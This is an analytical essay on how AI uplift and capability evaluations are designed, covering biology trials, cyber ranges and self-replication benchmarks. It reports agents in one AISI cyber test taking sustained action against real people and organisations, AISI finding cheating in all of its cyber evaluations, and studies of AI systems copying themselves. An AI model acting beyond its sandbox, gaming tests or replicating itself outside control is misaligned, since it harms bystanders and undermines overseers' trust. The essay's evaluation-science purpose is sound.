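Most of the people in these trials had doctorates. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study of what AI adds for people without doctorates, run by researchers at the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio. The researchers wanted to improve on earlier trials that had tested one model at a time on groups of about ten. Their 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems for up to 13 hours each, with either the internet alone or several leading models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

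Ten of the novices had no scientific background. They alternated between working with and without AI, mostly on short questions. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one longer task, either with AI or without it.

After statistical adjustment, average accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, a ratio of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), not of success rates. Novices with AI also outscored experts without it on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison.

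The scoring makes these ratios larger than partial credit would. In several of the problem sets, participants had to pick out every true statement from a list, and the main score counted only perfect answers. Suppose a question has five statements and a novice judges each one correctly 55% of the time. The chance of a perfect answer is 5%. If AI raises the success rate on each statement to 70%, the chance of a perfect answer rises to 17%. Improving by a factor of 1.3 on each statement therefore improves the score on the whole question by a factor of more than 3. The larger factor is the relevant measure of uplift if a single mistake spoils the result; otherwise, the smaller one is. The team also measured how many changes each answer needed to become correct, and the AI group did better by that measure too.

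The one exception was the task that most resembled a full workflow, which used a version of the long-form virology test that the evaluators had split into six parts. After two hours of preparation, participants worked through the parts in order, with up to an hour for the first and two hours for each of the others. The group without AI scored 0.582 on average and the AI group 0.534, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on part four but worse on parts two, three and five.

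Several features of the design could explain this. Everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues comment that this made the task closer to interpreting a paper than to searching the literature, and probably reduced the uplift that the study could measure. The paper was a reference input for planning, much as supplied plasmids were for laboratory work. Supplying it removed the need to search, which AI does well, and gave the internet group the source they most needed. The AI models did not receive the paper, so a novice who relied on a model's answer might have followed a different source from the one they had been given.

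About 15 people did the task, which is too few to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. The instructions for the last part left out a requirement that three of its ten criteria depended on, so graders scored participants on the other seven. This complicates any comparison with models working alone, but it doesn't bias the comparison between the two groups, because both had the same instructions.

On many of the other problem sets, models working alone did better than novices who were using them. On one test of basic laboratory knowledge, models alone scored 0.49 and novices using them scored 0.25. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. This is compatible with the finding that inexperienced users carry errors forward, because the two findings concern different kinds of task. If a model answers short questions correctly more often than the user would, the user does better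 by accepting its answers, and each mistake affects only one question. In a long plan, a user who accepts everything will also accept any error that ruins the whole plan. For a novice who can't tell good advice from bad, deferring may still be the best choice, but high scores on separate questions would then overstate how often deferring produces a complete plan.

### From a sound plan to a finished product

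Anthropic emphasizes that a large gap would remain between writing a protocol that earns full marks and carrying it out, because the procedure in its trial is difficult even for experts. The Active Site trial gives a rough idea of this gap for novices on a simpler task, since fewer than half of those who chose the right pieces of DNA and a workable method succeeded at cloning.

It is tempting to treat the share of sound plans as an upper limit on the share of people who could finish. That would be correct if people always followed their first plan, but some of those who start with a bad one find out and change it. The full calculation is:

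P(finish) = P(sound plan) × P(finish, given a sound plan) + P(unsound plan) × P(finish, given an unsound plan)

Suppose AI raises the share of people with a sound plan from 10% to 30%, and 40% of people with a sound plan can carry it out. If nobody ever repairs a bad plan, AI raises the share who finish from 4% to 12%. The risk ratio is 3, the same as on the paper test. Now suppose that 5% of people with a bad plan repair it during the work and finish. The shares become 8.5% and 15.5%, and the ratio falls to 1.8, because people working without AI correct some of the errors in the laboratory that it would have prevented.

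AI could also help during the lab work, for example by interpreting a photograph of a failed experiment. If that raised the share of people who could carry out a sound plan from 40% to 60%, and the other figures stayed the same, 21.5% would finish with AI and the ratio would be 2.5. A test that ends with the written plan measures neither this help nor any harm from bad advice during the lab work.

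No study yet provides all the numbers for one group of people. Anthropic's protocols came from biologists with doctorates, while the Active Site results came from novices working with a harmless virus and older models. Multiplying one study's success rate by the other's would therefore not give a valid rate for either group. A laboratory trial could estimate the missing numbers by giving some participants a plan that experts had checked and asking the others to write and follow their own.

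## Complete runs by AI agents

When a whole workflow takes place on computers, an evaluator can have an AI agent carry it out instead of only writing a plan. Within one attempt, the agent can try a route, find that it fails and look for another. For example, an evaluator can let an agent attack a simulated computer network, check automatically whether it reached its goal, and start the next run on a fresh copy. Complete runs are rarely possible in biology, where cells take weeks to grow, every attempt uses up materials and staff time, and the finished product of the workflows that worry evaluators most would itself be dangerous.

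Each run is also cheap. A long attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost roughly $85, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The attempt used 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The method is safe only if the agents stay inside the simulation, and they don't always. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people and organisations.

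### From isolated challenges to ranges

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the evaluator hides a piece of text, the flag, on a deliberately vulnerable system, and the agent succeeds by finding it. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that these challenges are useful for testing AI because a program can grade them by comparing two pieces of text, and because public competitions show how long human teams needed. AISI needs to test quickly because it often has only a short time with a new model before release.

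Ghanem also lists what these challenges leave out. Most run only on Linux, and the few machines involved are usually all visible to one another, so the agent has little exploring to do. False leads are rare, as is monitoring that might catch an intruder. Much of the missing work is too tedious to put in a competition, but Ghanem suspects it includes the bottlenecks evaluators most need to measure.

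*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of whole challenges with their parts. It used 40 challenges from professional-level capture-the-flag competitions and added questions about the intermediate stages of each one. The agent received only the goal in unguided runs, while in guided runs it worked through the questions in order, the last of which asked for the flag.

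| Model | Challenges solved, unguided | Challenges solved, guided | Average share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

All four models had a much higher success rate on the questions than on the full challenges. o1-preview did best on the questions but solved fewer challenges unguided than two of the others. Guidance had no consistent effect. With it, Llama solved three more challenges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one fewer (each challenge is worth 2.5 percentage points). Knowing the stages should help an agent that plans badly, but a fixed list can also lead it away from a route it would have completed.

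Without guidance, none of the models tested on Cybench in 2024 solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had solved every Cybench challenge in Anthropic's test set, according to the model's system card, so guidance could not have raised its score.

The gap between performance on individual tasks and on complete runs has persisted since the benchmark. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a draft paper by a company that tests models for cyber capability, reports that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they must put them in order or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks "underestimate operational risk". But the failures it describes imply the opposite, because a model that can do the individual tasks but can't combine them is less dangerous than its task scores suggest.

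In a cyber range, an agent must connect the steps of an attack itself. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes the steps as checkpoints along a largely sequential path. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the evaluators group the steps into nine milestones and score progress by the milestones reached.

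The range follows the end-to-end design in most respects, because the agent decides what to do next, depends on its own earlier results, and has one token budget for all the steps. But the evaluator gives the agent access to the network at the start, and a real attacker would first have to gain it. This initial access therefore works like a reference input.

### Three finished runs in ten

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports decoupled and end-to-end results for the same model. Mythos Preview solved 73% of isolated expert-level challenges, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step end-to-end task, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

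An isolated expert challenge is typically harder than a step in an attack, because AISI chose the challenges to be hard, while an attack also includes plenty of routine work. If each of the 32 steps had the 73% success rate of an expert challenge, the product rule would put the chance of finishing a run at 0.73³², or about 0.00004. That is one finished run in 24,000, which is unrealistically low. A run with a 30% chance of success is about as hard as four expert challenges in a row.

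An agent in a range can also retry a failed step until it runs out of tokens. If it had three independent tries at each step, a 73% chance per try would become 98% per step, and the chance of finishing all 32 steps would rise to 53%. The challenge score doesn't measure the effect of retries, so the same score can imply near-certain failure or better-than-even odds of success, depending on the assumed number of tries.

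Working backwards from the finished runs is more informative. If every step had the same chance of success, that chance would have to be 96.3% for 30% of runs to finish. The average run would then complete about 18 steps, fewer than the 22 that AISI observed. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the results allow the same comparison. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished one run in ten, while the most capable models tested earlier finished six and seven in ten.

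| Model | Finished runs | Constant step rate that fits | Average steps predicted | Average steps observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 93.1% | 12 | 17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | 96.3% | 18 | 22 |
| Leading US models | 13 of 20 | 98.7% | 26 | 28.5 |

(The last row assumes that CAISI's average of 28.5 steps comes from the same two models as the 13 finished runs.)

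In each row, agents got further than a constant success rate per step would predict. For Mythos Preview, the three finished runs account for 96 of the 220 steps completed, so the seven unfinished runs averaged nearly 18 steps each, compared with a prediction of about 12. The most likely explanation is that the early steps are easier than the later ones, so failures are concentrated at a few obstacles further along the path. If some runs had instead gone badly from the start, the average would be lower than predicted.

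A run can also end late because it runs out of tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress at the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more. Some of its seven unfinished runs may only have needed more tokens.

GLM-5.2, another model with downloadable weights, kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that a step count like this doesn't show whether an agent lacks the skill for one particular step or can't sustain a long plan. An evaluator could test this by starting a fresh run just before the step where the agent stalled. An agent that still fails there probably lacks the skill.

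Ten runs is also a very small sample. The 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 runs is about 7% to 65%. With a constant success rate of 97.6% per step, a model would average the observed 22 steps and have a 46% chance of completing each run. It would still complete three or fewer of ten runs about a quarter of the time. The sample for Mythos Preview alone is therefore weak evidence against a constant rate. The evidence is stronger because the discrepancy has the same direction in all three rows, but all three come from the same range and may only reflect where its designers put the hard steps.

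In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer version's lead over the older one could easily be luck. If both versions had a 45% chance of finishing each run, two sets of ten runs would differ by three or more finishes about a quarter of the time.

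Results on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control equipment, are firmer evidence of improvement. No model had finished it before the newer version of Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary computers, so AISI could draw no conclusion about its skill with industrial systems. In an end-to-end test, an agent that fails early doesn't reach the later steps, so its ability to do them isn't measured. A separate test of the industrial steps, with access supplied, would have measured that ability in April.

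### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

Toby Ord proposed a simple rule for how success declines with the length of a task in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). In his model, an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of work, where a minute means the time a human would need. The chance of finishing a task of length t is then:

P(finish) = 2^(−t/h)

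Here h is the agent's half-life, the length of task that it completes half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. This is the same product rule, with minutes in place of steps. Tasks must be much shorter for the agent to complete them reliably. It completes 80% of tasks that last about 19 minutes, and reaches 99% only on tasks that last less than one minute.

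Ord fitted the model to METR's results on software and research tasks. METR had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 59-minute tasks half the time and 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. The model predicts 19 minutes for the 80% figure, which is reasonably close. As tasks got longer, people's success rate fell more slowly than the model predicts, and Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes.

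The fit became much worse for later models. METR's first estimates of the time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. With a constant failure rate, the second figure would have been about 93 minutes. Opus 4.5 failed more of the short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict from its record on long ones.

One possible reason is that agents now catch more of their mistakes. Another is that tasks differ in ways that length doesn't capture. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of the tasks and half an hour on the rest. It completes 59% of one-hour tasks and 38% of four-hour tasks. Assuming a single constant failure rate, the 59% result would predict only 12% for four-hour tasks. The agent's failure rate on any given task never changes, so the mixture alone produces the slower decline. Differences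 between the novices in the Active Site trial had a similar effect on how many finished.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues removed those differences and found a departure in the opposite direction. They gave models one trivial operation to repeat many times, along with the plan and all the necessary information. Accuracy at each step fell as the run went on, partly because models made more errors when their context contained their own earlier errors. Larger models did this too, but models that reason at length before answering largely avoided it. An agent that doesn't reason this way would do worse on a long workflow than its performance on fresh, separate steps suggests.

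If GPT-5.5 finishes a 20-hour range 30% of the time, as in AISI's tests, a constant failure rate implies it should complete an eight-hour task 62% of the time and a 12-hour task 49% of the time. Yet of AISI's six longest isolated tasks, which take an expert 8 to 12 hours, GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. It solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

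The range was much harder for GPT-5.5 than its length alone would predict. The extra difficulty may come from integration, since the agent has to find its way around a network and remember what it learned elsewhere. It may also be an artefact of rough human times, since AISI timed few people on the six longest tasks and the 20 hours for the range is an estimate. Either way, an evaluator can't calculate a model's chance of finishing a two-day attack just from knowing that it can finish isolated tasks lasting a working day.

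### Ranges without defenders

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are complete workflows, but agents ran them under unusually easy conditions. AISI notes that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The designers of The Last Ones had also planted a route for the attacker to find. AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access.

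Even a small chance of detection at each step would greatly reduce an agent's chance of finishing. Suppose a model finishes 60% of undefended runs, and a defender has a 2% chance of detecting and shutting out the model at each of 32 steps. The model's chance of finishing falls to 31%, or to 12% if the defender's chance is 5% per step. The retries that help an agent through an undefended range would also give a defender more activity to notice. A cautious agent might avoid some detection by working more quietly, but it has no reason to try on a range without alarms, so the recorded runs are a poor guide to how stealthy it could be.

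AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. AISI published results on 1 December showing that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished. An equipment fault cut short a twelfth run.

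These results are much stronger than three in ten. Twelve successes in 12 attempts give a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 100% for the success rate. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

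OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve Zero Energy in any attempt. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that Sol had achieved the best result of any model on The Last Ones a few months earlier. Both tests are end-to-end, so the obstacles the agent faces evidently matter more here than whether a test covers the whole workflow.

Zero Energy still lacks several of the obstacles in a real attack. It has automated protection on its machines, but no security team and no AI system responding to alerts. AISI turned off one important Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation, and disabled the models' safeguards against misuse. A real company network would also have real users, old and badly documented systems and, usually, cloud services. Some of those differences would help an attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies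 Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks, but warns that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

A router error in the set-up also made the run shorter than AISI had intended, because the models could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. They still had no passwords, and most of the difficulty remained, but AISI had in effect supplied one more intermediate result. AISI plans to test future models from starting points both outside and inside the network, which would show how much breaking into the outer systems contributes.

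In any complete run, the agent may take a route that the evaluator didn't plan. A real attacker would also look for shortcuts, but some shortcuts exist only because the evaluator made a mistake or left the answer within reach. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If the score depends only on the final result, a finished run doesn't prove that the agent carried out the workflow, so someone has to read the record of what it did.

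Active defenders would make tests more realistic. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a report for RAND, argue that evaluators probably need them now that simpler settings are too easy for models, but note that such tests cost much more to build and that the result depends on the defenders' skill. This makes models harder to compare, because a difference in their scores is weak evidence about the models if one faced an alert team and the other a tired one. Automated defences are easier to repeat exactly, and Irregular uses monitoring tools that respond to the attacker, along with simulated employees who vary in how easily they are tricked.

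### Self-replication in parts and as a whole

Two studies from early 2025 gave very different impressions of whether AI systems could copy themselves and keep running outside human control. The study that tested a complete run produced alarming results, while the one that tested components separately was more reassuring. This is the opposite of what one would expect if end-to-end tests were always harder.

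AISI's *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divides autonomous replication into four parts: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, getting hold of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), setting up a copy on new machines, and keeping that copy running for a long time. It covers these parts with 20 families of tasks, some at several levels of difficulty, and tests five leading models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine when only the hardest versions were counted. Models could rent computing power and copy weights out of systems with simple protections, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would reliably keep running.

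Success at least once in ten attempts is a generous standard. If attempts are independent, a model with a 50% chance of meeting it has a less than 7% chance of success on each attempt. A model could meet the standard on every component and still almost never complete all of them in a single run. Even under this standard, the models failed enough components for AISI's researchers to conclude that they posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time.

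In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (March 2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested self-replication as a single end-to-end task. They counted a run as successful if the system produced a separate, working copy of itself without human help. Of 32 systems, 11 succeeded at least once, including one built on a model small enough to run on a personal computer.

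The success of a small model strongly suggests that the task was easy. The system began in a prepared environment with access to its own files, and it did not have to earn money, get past an identity check, steal well-guarded weights or stop anyone from deleting the copy. RepliBench tried to make those parts realistic, and much stronger models failed at some of them. Pan and colleagues showed that the systems could plan and finish a technical job with several steps and deal with obstacles. The gap between that and escaping human control is much larger than the term "self-replication" suggests.

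The two studies tested mostly different models, so they don't show a single system passing the whole task while failing its parts. CAISI's results for Kimi K3 come closer to showing that. Kimi K3 completed the whole 32-step attack in The Last Ones in one of ten runs. CAISI also tested it on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The agent must turn a known flaw into a working attack, which is only one component of a real intrusion. Kimi K3 scored 32% for partial progress but never gained full control over what the program runs, the most serious outcome. The leading models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

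Kimi K3 can probably do real damage to a neglected network but very little to a well-maintained one. A weakness planted in a practice network can be far easier to exploit than a flaw in a browser that professional engineers maintain. Readers might therefore conclude from the finished run alone that the model had every skill an attacker needs, or from the browser results alone that it couldn't carry out an attack at all.

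## Why evaluators split workflows, and designs in between

When each step depends on the one before, few participants may reach the later steps. This happened in the three-day Los Alamos pilot, where participants had to use each day's results the next day. On the first attempt, four of the five internet users and all five AI users passed day one, but only one internet user and three AI users were left after day two. All four passed day three.

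Comparing one success out of one with three out of three gives almost no information about whether AI helps with the third day. In a larger study with the same pass rates, only one in five members of the internet group would reach day three, so an evaluator would have to recruit 100 people for that group to observe 20 on day three. Those 20 would also be the people who had done well on the first two days, so comparing them with the AI users who got that far would no longer compare randomly assigned groups.

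*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends dividing a protocol into segments, each of which people can attempt even if they failed the one before. It also recommends protocols with high "resolution", meaning that almost nobody can complete them without AI, because a study can't detect uplift if most of the control group succeeds anyway. But most of the control group will fail partway through a protocol that hard, and dividing it into segments keeps them in the study.

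### What ten people can show

Three of the five AI users and one of the five internet users completed all three days on the first attempt. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, calls the direction of this result suggestive, but the evidence is weak. If the same four people would have finished with or without AI, random assignment would still have put at least three of them in the AI group 26% of the time.

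The paper's results for two attempts are inconsistent. It reports that one more member of the internet group succeeded on the second attempt, which would make two, but then gives the total as three of five. Its table of individual results shows that two more internet users passed the daily checks on their second attempt, but the final laboratory analysis found the protein in only one of their samples. The paper seems to use the laboratory analysis when it counts one additional success and the daily checks when it gives the total.

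The second attempts also differed in length. Two of the internet users who had failed on day two apparently restarted from that day, while the two AI users who had failed on day two repeated day one first. Restarting from the failed step is easier, so even this chained test was partly decoupled for some participants.

Expert help makes the results harder to interpret. When people got stuck, an expert helped them continue, for example by working with them on another prompt for the model. People using AI therefore got help with using it, which is part of what the study was meant to measure. Experts also gave brief guidance before a second attempt. The Los Alamos team found that people without AI could mostly complete the task, but warned against relying on this finding because of the expert help.

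The team concluded that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical power, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too difficult to measure. It recommends keeping detailed records of what people did and where they went wrong. A study of ten people can reveal that a model's instructions to novices repeatedly mention buttons that don't exist, but it can't show how often such errors prevent success or whether AI prevents more failures than it causes. Variation between people is a reason to recruit more participants and assign them to groups at random.

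### How many people a trial needs

Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers often aim for 80%. For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the success rate without AI and p₁ the rate with it. The factor 7.85 gives 80% power in a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level.

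The usual statistical argument for testing single steps is that people pass them much more often than they finish a workflow, so a study needs fewer participants to detect the same change in odds. Suppose AI doubles the odds of success. If 6% of people succeed without AI, roughly the share who completed the core tasks in the Active Site trial, the rate rises to 11.3%, and a study needs about 435 people per group to detect the change. If 50% succeed without AI, the rate rises to 66.7%, and a study needs about 133 people per group.

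The argument depends on describing the effect as an odds ratio. The table shows what happens if a different measure of the effect stays the same.

| Effect of AI | People per group if 6% succeed without AI | People per group if 50% succeed without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles the odds | 435 (6% to 11.3%) | 133 (50% to 66.7%) |
| Multiplies the success rate by 1.33 | 2,550 (6% to 8%) | 133 (50% to 66.7%) |
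| Adds 5.3 percentage points | 435 (6% to 11.3%) | 1,380 (50% to 55.3%) |

A gain of a given number of percentage points is easier to detect when success is rare, because results vary less from sample to sample when nearly everyone fails. A low success rate is a problem mainly because it usually makes the gain small.

Splitting a workflow makes it much easier to detect uplift concentrated in one step, but can make it harder to detect uplift spread across all the steps. Take a workflow of three independent steps, each with a 50% pass rate. If AI raises the rate to 66.7% at every step, the share of people who finish rises from 12.5% to 29.6%. An end-to-end trial can detect this with about 85 people per group, fewer than the 133 needed to detect the gain at any one step. If AI improves only one step, the share who finish rises to only 16.7%, and the end-to-end trial needs about 1,120 people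 per group, while a trial of that step alone still needs 133.

Hong and colleagues planned for the second kind of effect. They calculated that about 75 people per group would give 90% power to detect the large rise in completion they expected, using a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. They recruited almost exactly that many. But so few people in the internet group finished that the power was only about 36% for a doubling of the odds and 73% for a tripling. Five people succeeded in the internet group and four in the AI group, which would have needed 13 for a statistically significant result.

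A similar calculation for cell culture, which 55% of the internet group passed, gives about 66% power to detect a doubling of the odds with the same participants. Cloning, virus production and RNA quantification helped less because most people failed them. To benefit from splitting, an evaluator has to choose moderately difficult steps, which requires estimating beforehand how well novices will do. Hong and colleagues had consulted experts and run pilot tests, but novices still did much worse than expected at cloning and virus production.

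### Tasks that were too hard or too easy

RAND encountered the same floor effect in computer security. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes its randomised trial for AISI, in which 157 people attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Sperisen and colleagues later wrote that participants almost never solved the harder challenges, even with AI, and that the trial found no statistically significant uplift. The challenges were already separate, so splitting a workflow doesn't prevent a floor effect if the parts are still too difficult.

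Anthropic's small laboratory trial in 2024 had the opposite problem. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that eight people followed basic biology protocols, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. Everyone did surprisingly well, which left AI little room to improve the results. Anthropic saw no uplift but considered the trial inconclusive. It took the results as a sign that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people had thought, at least for simple procedures.

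The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported more success with AI in its own hands-on work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together two years of its tests. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those using only the internet, and it tested this capability in a real laboratory. It also found that novices with access to a language model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

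The fivefold increase is uplift in writing a protocol, and it doesn't show how many of the writers could carry it out. The second finding is about absolute success, so it doesn't by itself show how many novices would have succeeded without AI. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* goes further in its summary, describing such work as previously out of reach for non-experts. The Active Site trial is a reason for caution about that phrase, since more than half of its internet group succeeded at cell culture.

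### Safety and diagnosis

Splitting a workflow can also make a test safer. Hong and colleagues made their tasks "chemically and biologically discontinuous" for safety. They don't explain the rule further, but it is evidently meant to prevent anyone from combining the products into something hazardous. The Los Alamos team similarly proposes rejecting any protocol whose materials are harmless separately but hazardous together, even if the instructions never call for mixing them.

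Evaluators can sometimes test a full workflow safely by choosing one that is harmless throughout, as in the Los Alamos pilot. But a full run also teaches participants how to organise a long project, and some of that experience could help them with a dangerous one. A harmless workflow that more closely resembles the dangerous one reveals more about the risk, but it also gives participants more useful practice. Separate tasks limit that practice by leaving out integration, and for the same reason they reveal less about the risk.

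A segmented test is also better for finding out why people fail. After a failed full run, the evaluator may know only that there is no usable product. If each segment starts with good inputs, the evaluator can count the mistakes in every segment, even among people who would have dropped out early in a full run. This can also show where safeguards would be most useful. After watching novices struggle with false instructions about machines, the Los Alamos team suggested that models could refuse to give specific directions for operating common laboratory equipment.

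However, evaluators can't always diagnose failures from segments. If everyone passes each segment but few people could finish the whole workflow, the segments contain no failure to investigate. Evaluators would have to watch people join the steps to find the cause.

### Cost and time

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, according to METR. That is between the costs METR gives for two large biology benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test (about $0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). METR considers a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run complicated operations, a bigger obstacle than money.

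The trial cost about $12,400 for each of its 153 participants. At that average, a trial with two groups of 435 people would cost almost $11 million. The actual cost would probably be lower, because most of the costs don't rise with the number of participants. Recruiting 870 novices who are free for eight weeks, and finding enough laboratory space for them, might be harder than raising the money.

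Splitting a workflow saves time by letting people work on several tasks at once. In a real project, virus production has to wait for finished plasmids. The Active Site team supplied them, so nobody had to wait for their own. Of the 23 people who produced virus, 14 never succeeded at cloning.

Separate steps are also easier to repeat. Every participant starts from the same reference input, and an evaluator can use it again a year later to compare a new model with an old one. In a full run, participants begin the later steps with products of varying quality, so a change in the results may have more than one cause.

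Developers need tests they can repeat quickly, because they typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four leading models came out during the Active Site trial alone. METR therefore proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year to check whether faster tests are still reliable. It also suggests a continuous trial that keeps recruiting people as new models appear. The Los Alamos team recommends using a few large laboratory studies to find where AI helps, then building tests of those points for evaluators to run on every model.

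### Gates and milestones

An evaluator can get some of these advantages without giving up the full run entirely. Several designs restore part of the connection between steps, and a gate restores the least. A gate is easy to add and preserves the delay caused by an early failure, but if the evaluator then supplies the input for the next step, a product that barely passed the gate causes no trouble later.

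Requiring participants to pass one step before starting the next also shrinks the sample. If half of them fail, an evaluator who needs 133 people per group at the next step has to recruit 266 per group, and those who pass are no longer a random selection. Letting everyone through after a fixed time, as the Active Site team did at micropipetting, keeps some of the penalty for failing while allowing most people to continue.

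Milestones provide more information without requiring more people to finish. The evaluator records the furthest point each person reaches and analyses all the stopping points together. Hong and colleagues used a common method, the proportional-odds model, which assumes that AI multiplies the odds of getting past each point by the same factor.

This can reduce the required sample. Suppose 20% of people stop at each of the first three points, 16% at the fourth and 15% at the fifth, and 9% finish. The evaluator would need about 100 people per group to detect a doubling of the odds, according to a standard formula for ordered outcomes, compared with about 306 if the evaluator counted only those who finished.

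The extra statistical power comes from treating early progress as evidence about finishing, which is a mistake if AI helps only with the early steps. In the Active Site cloning task, the AI group's odds of reaching the milestone were 1.29 times those of the internet group, but its odds of success were only 0.82 times as high. Both estimates are too uncertain to prove that the effect changed direction, but a single combined estimate would hide that possibility. An evaluator can check for it by estimating the effect at each point separately, but this gives up most of the extra power.

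The positions of the milestones matter too. Hong and colleagues found that theirs came too late in each task to distinguish people who had made good early progress from those who had hardly begun. Adding milestones takes little extra work if a log can record them automatically, but may require much more laboratory testing if staff have to inspect a sample at each one. Even a detailed record of where people stopped doesn't show how they would have done at the steps they never reached.

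### Replacing failed products

An evaluator can get results for every step by letting participants use their own products until one fails, recording the failure, and then providing a reference input so they can continue. Participants who finish without a reference input have completed the whole chain, and the others still contribute results for the later steps.

Suppose 40 of 100 people make a good product at step one, and the evaluator gives the other 60 a replacement. At step two, 24 of the 40 succeed with their own product and 24 of the 60 succeed with the replacement. The success rate for the whole chain is 24%, and the pass rate for step two is 48%. A strict end-to-end test would have produced no step-two results for the 60 people who failed step one, and a fully decoupled test would not have recorded how many people completed the chain.

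At step two, 60% of people using their own product pass, compared with 40% of the rest. People who failed step one may be less skilled, or making the product may teach something useful for step two. To separate these explanations, the evaluator could randomly choose half of the 40 people who succeeded at step one and give them a reference input in place of their own product. If that half did worse, the likely reason would be the experience or information lost in the swap.

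This design needs a stock of good products for every step and staff who can inspect each person's work without delaying it. Its main weakness is that the staff do part of the participants' job, because participants can tell whether their product was good by whether they receive a replacement. In a real attempt, they might have to find this out from a later failure. The chain's success rate will therefore tend to be higher than in an unassisted run.

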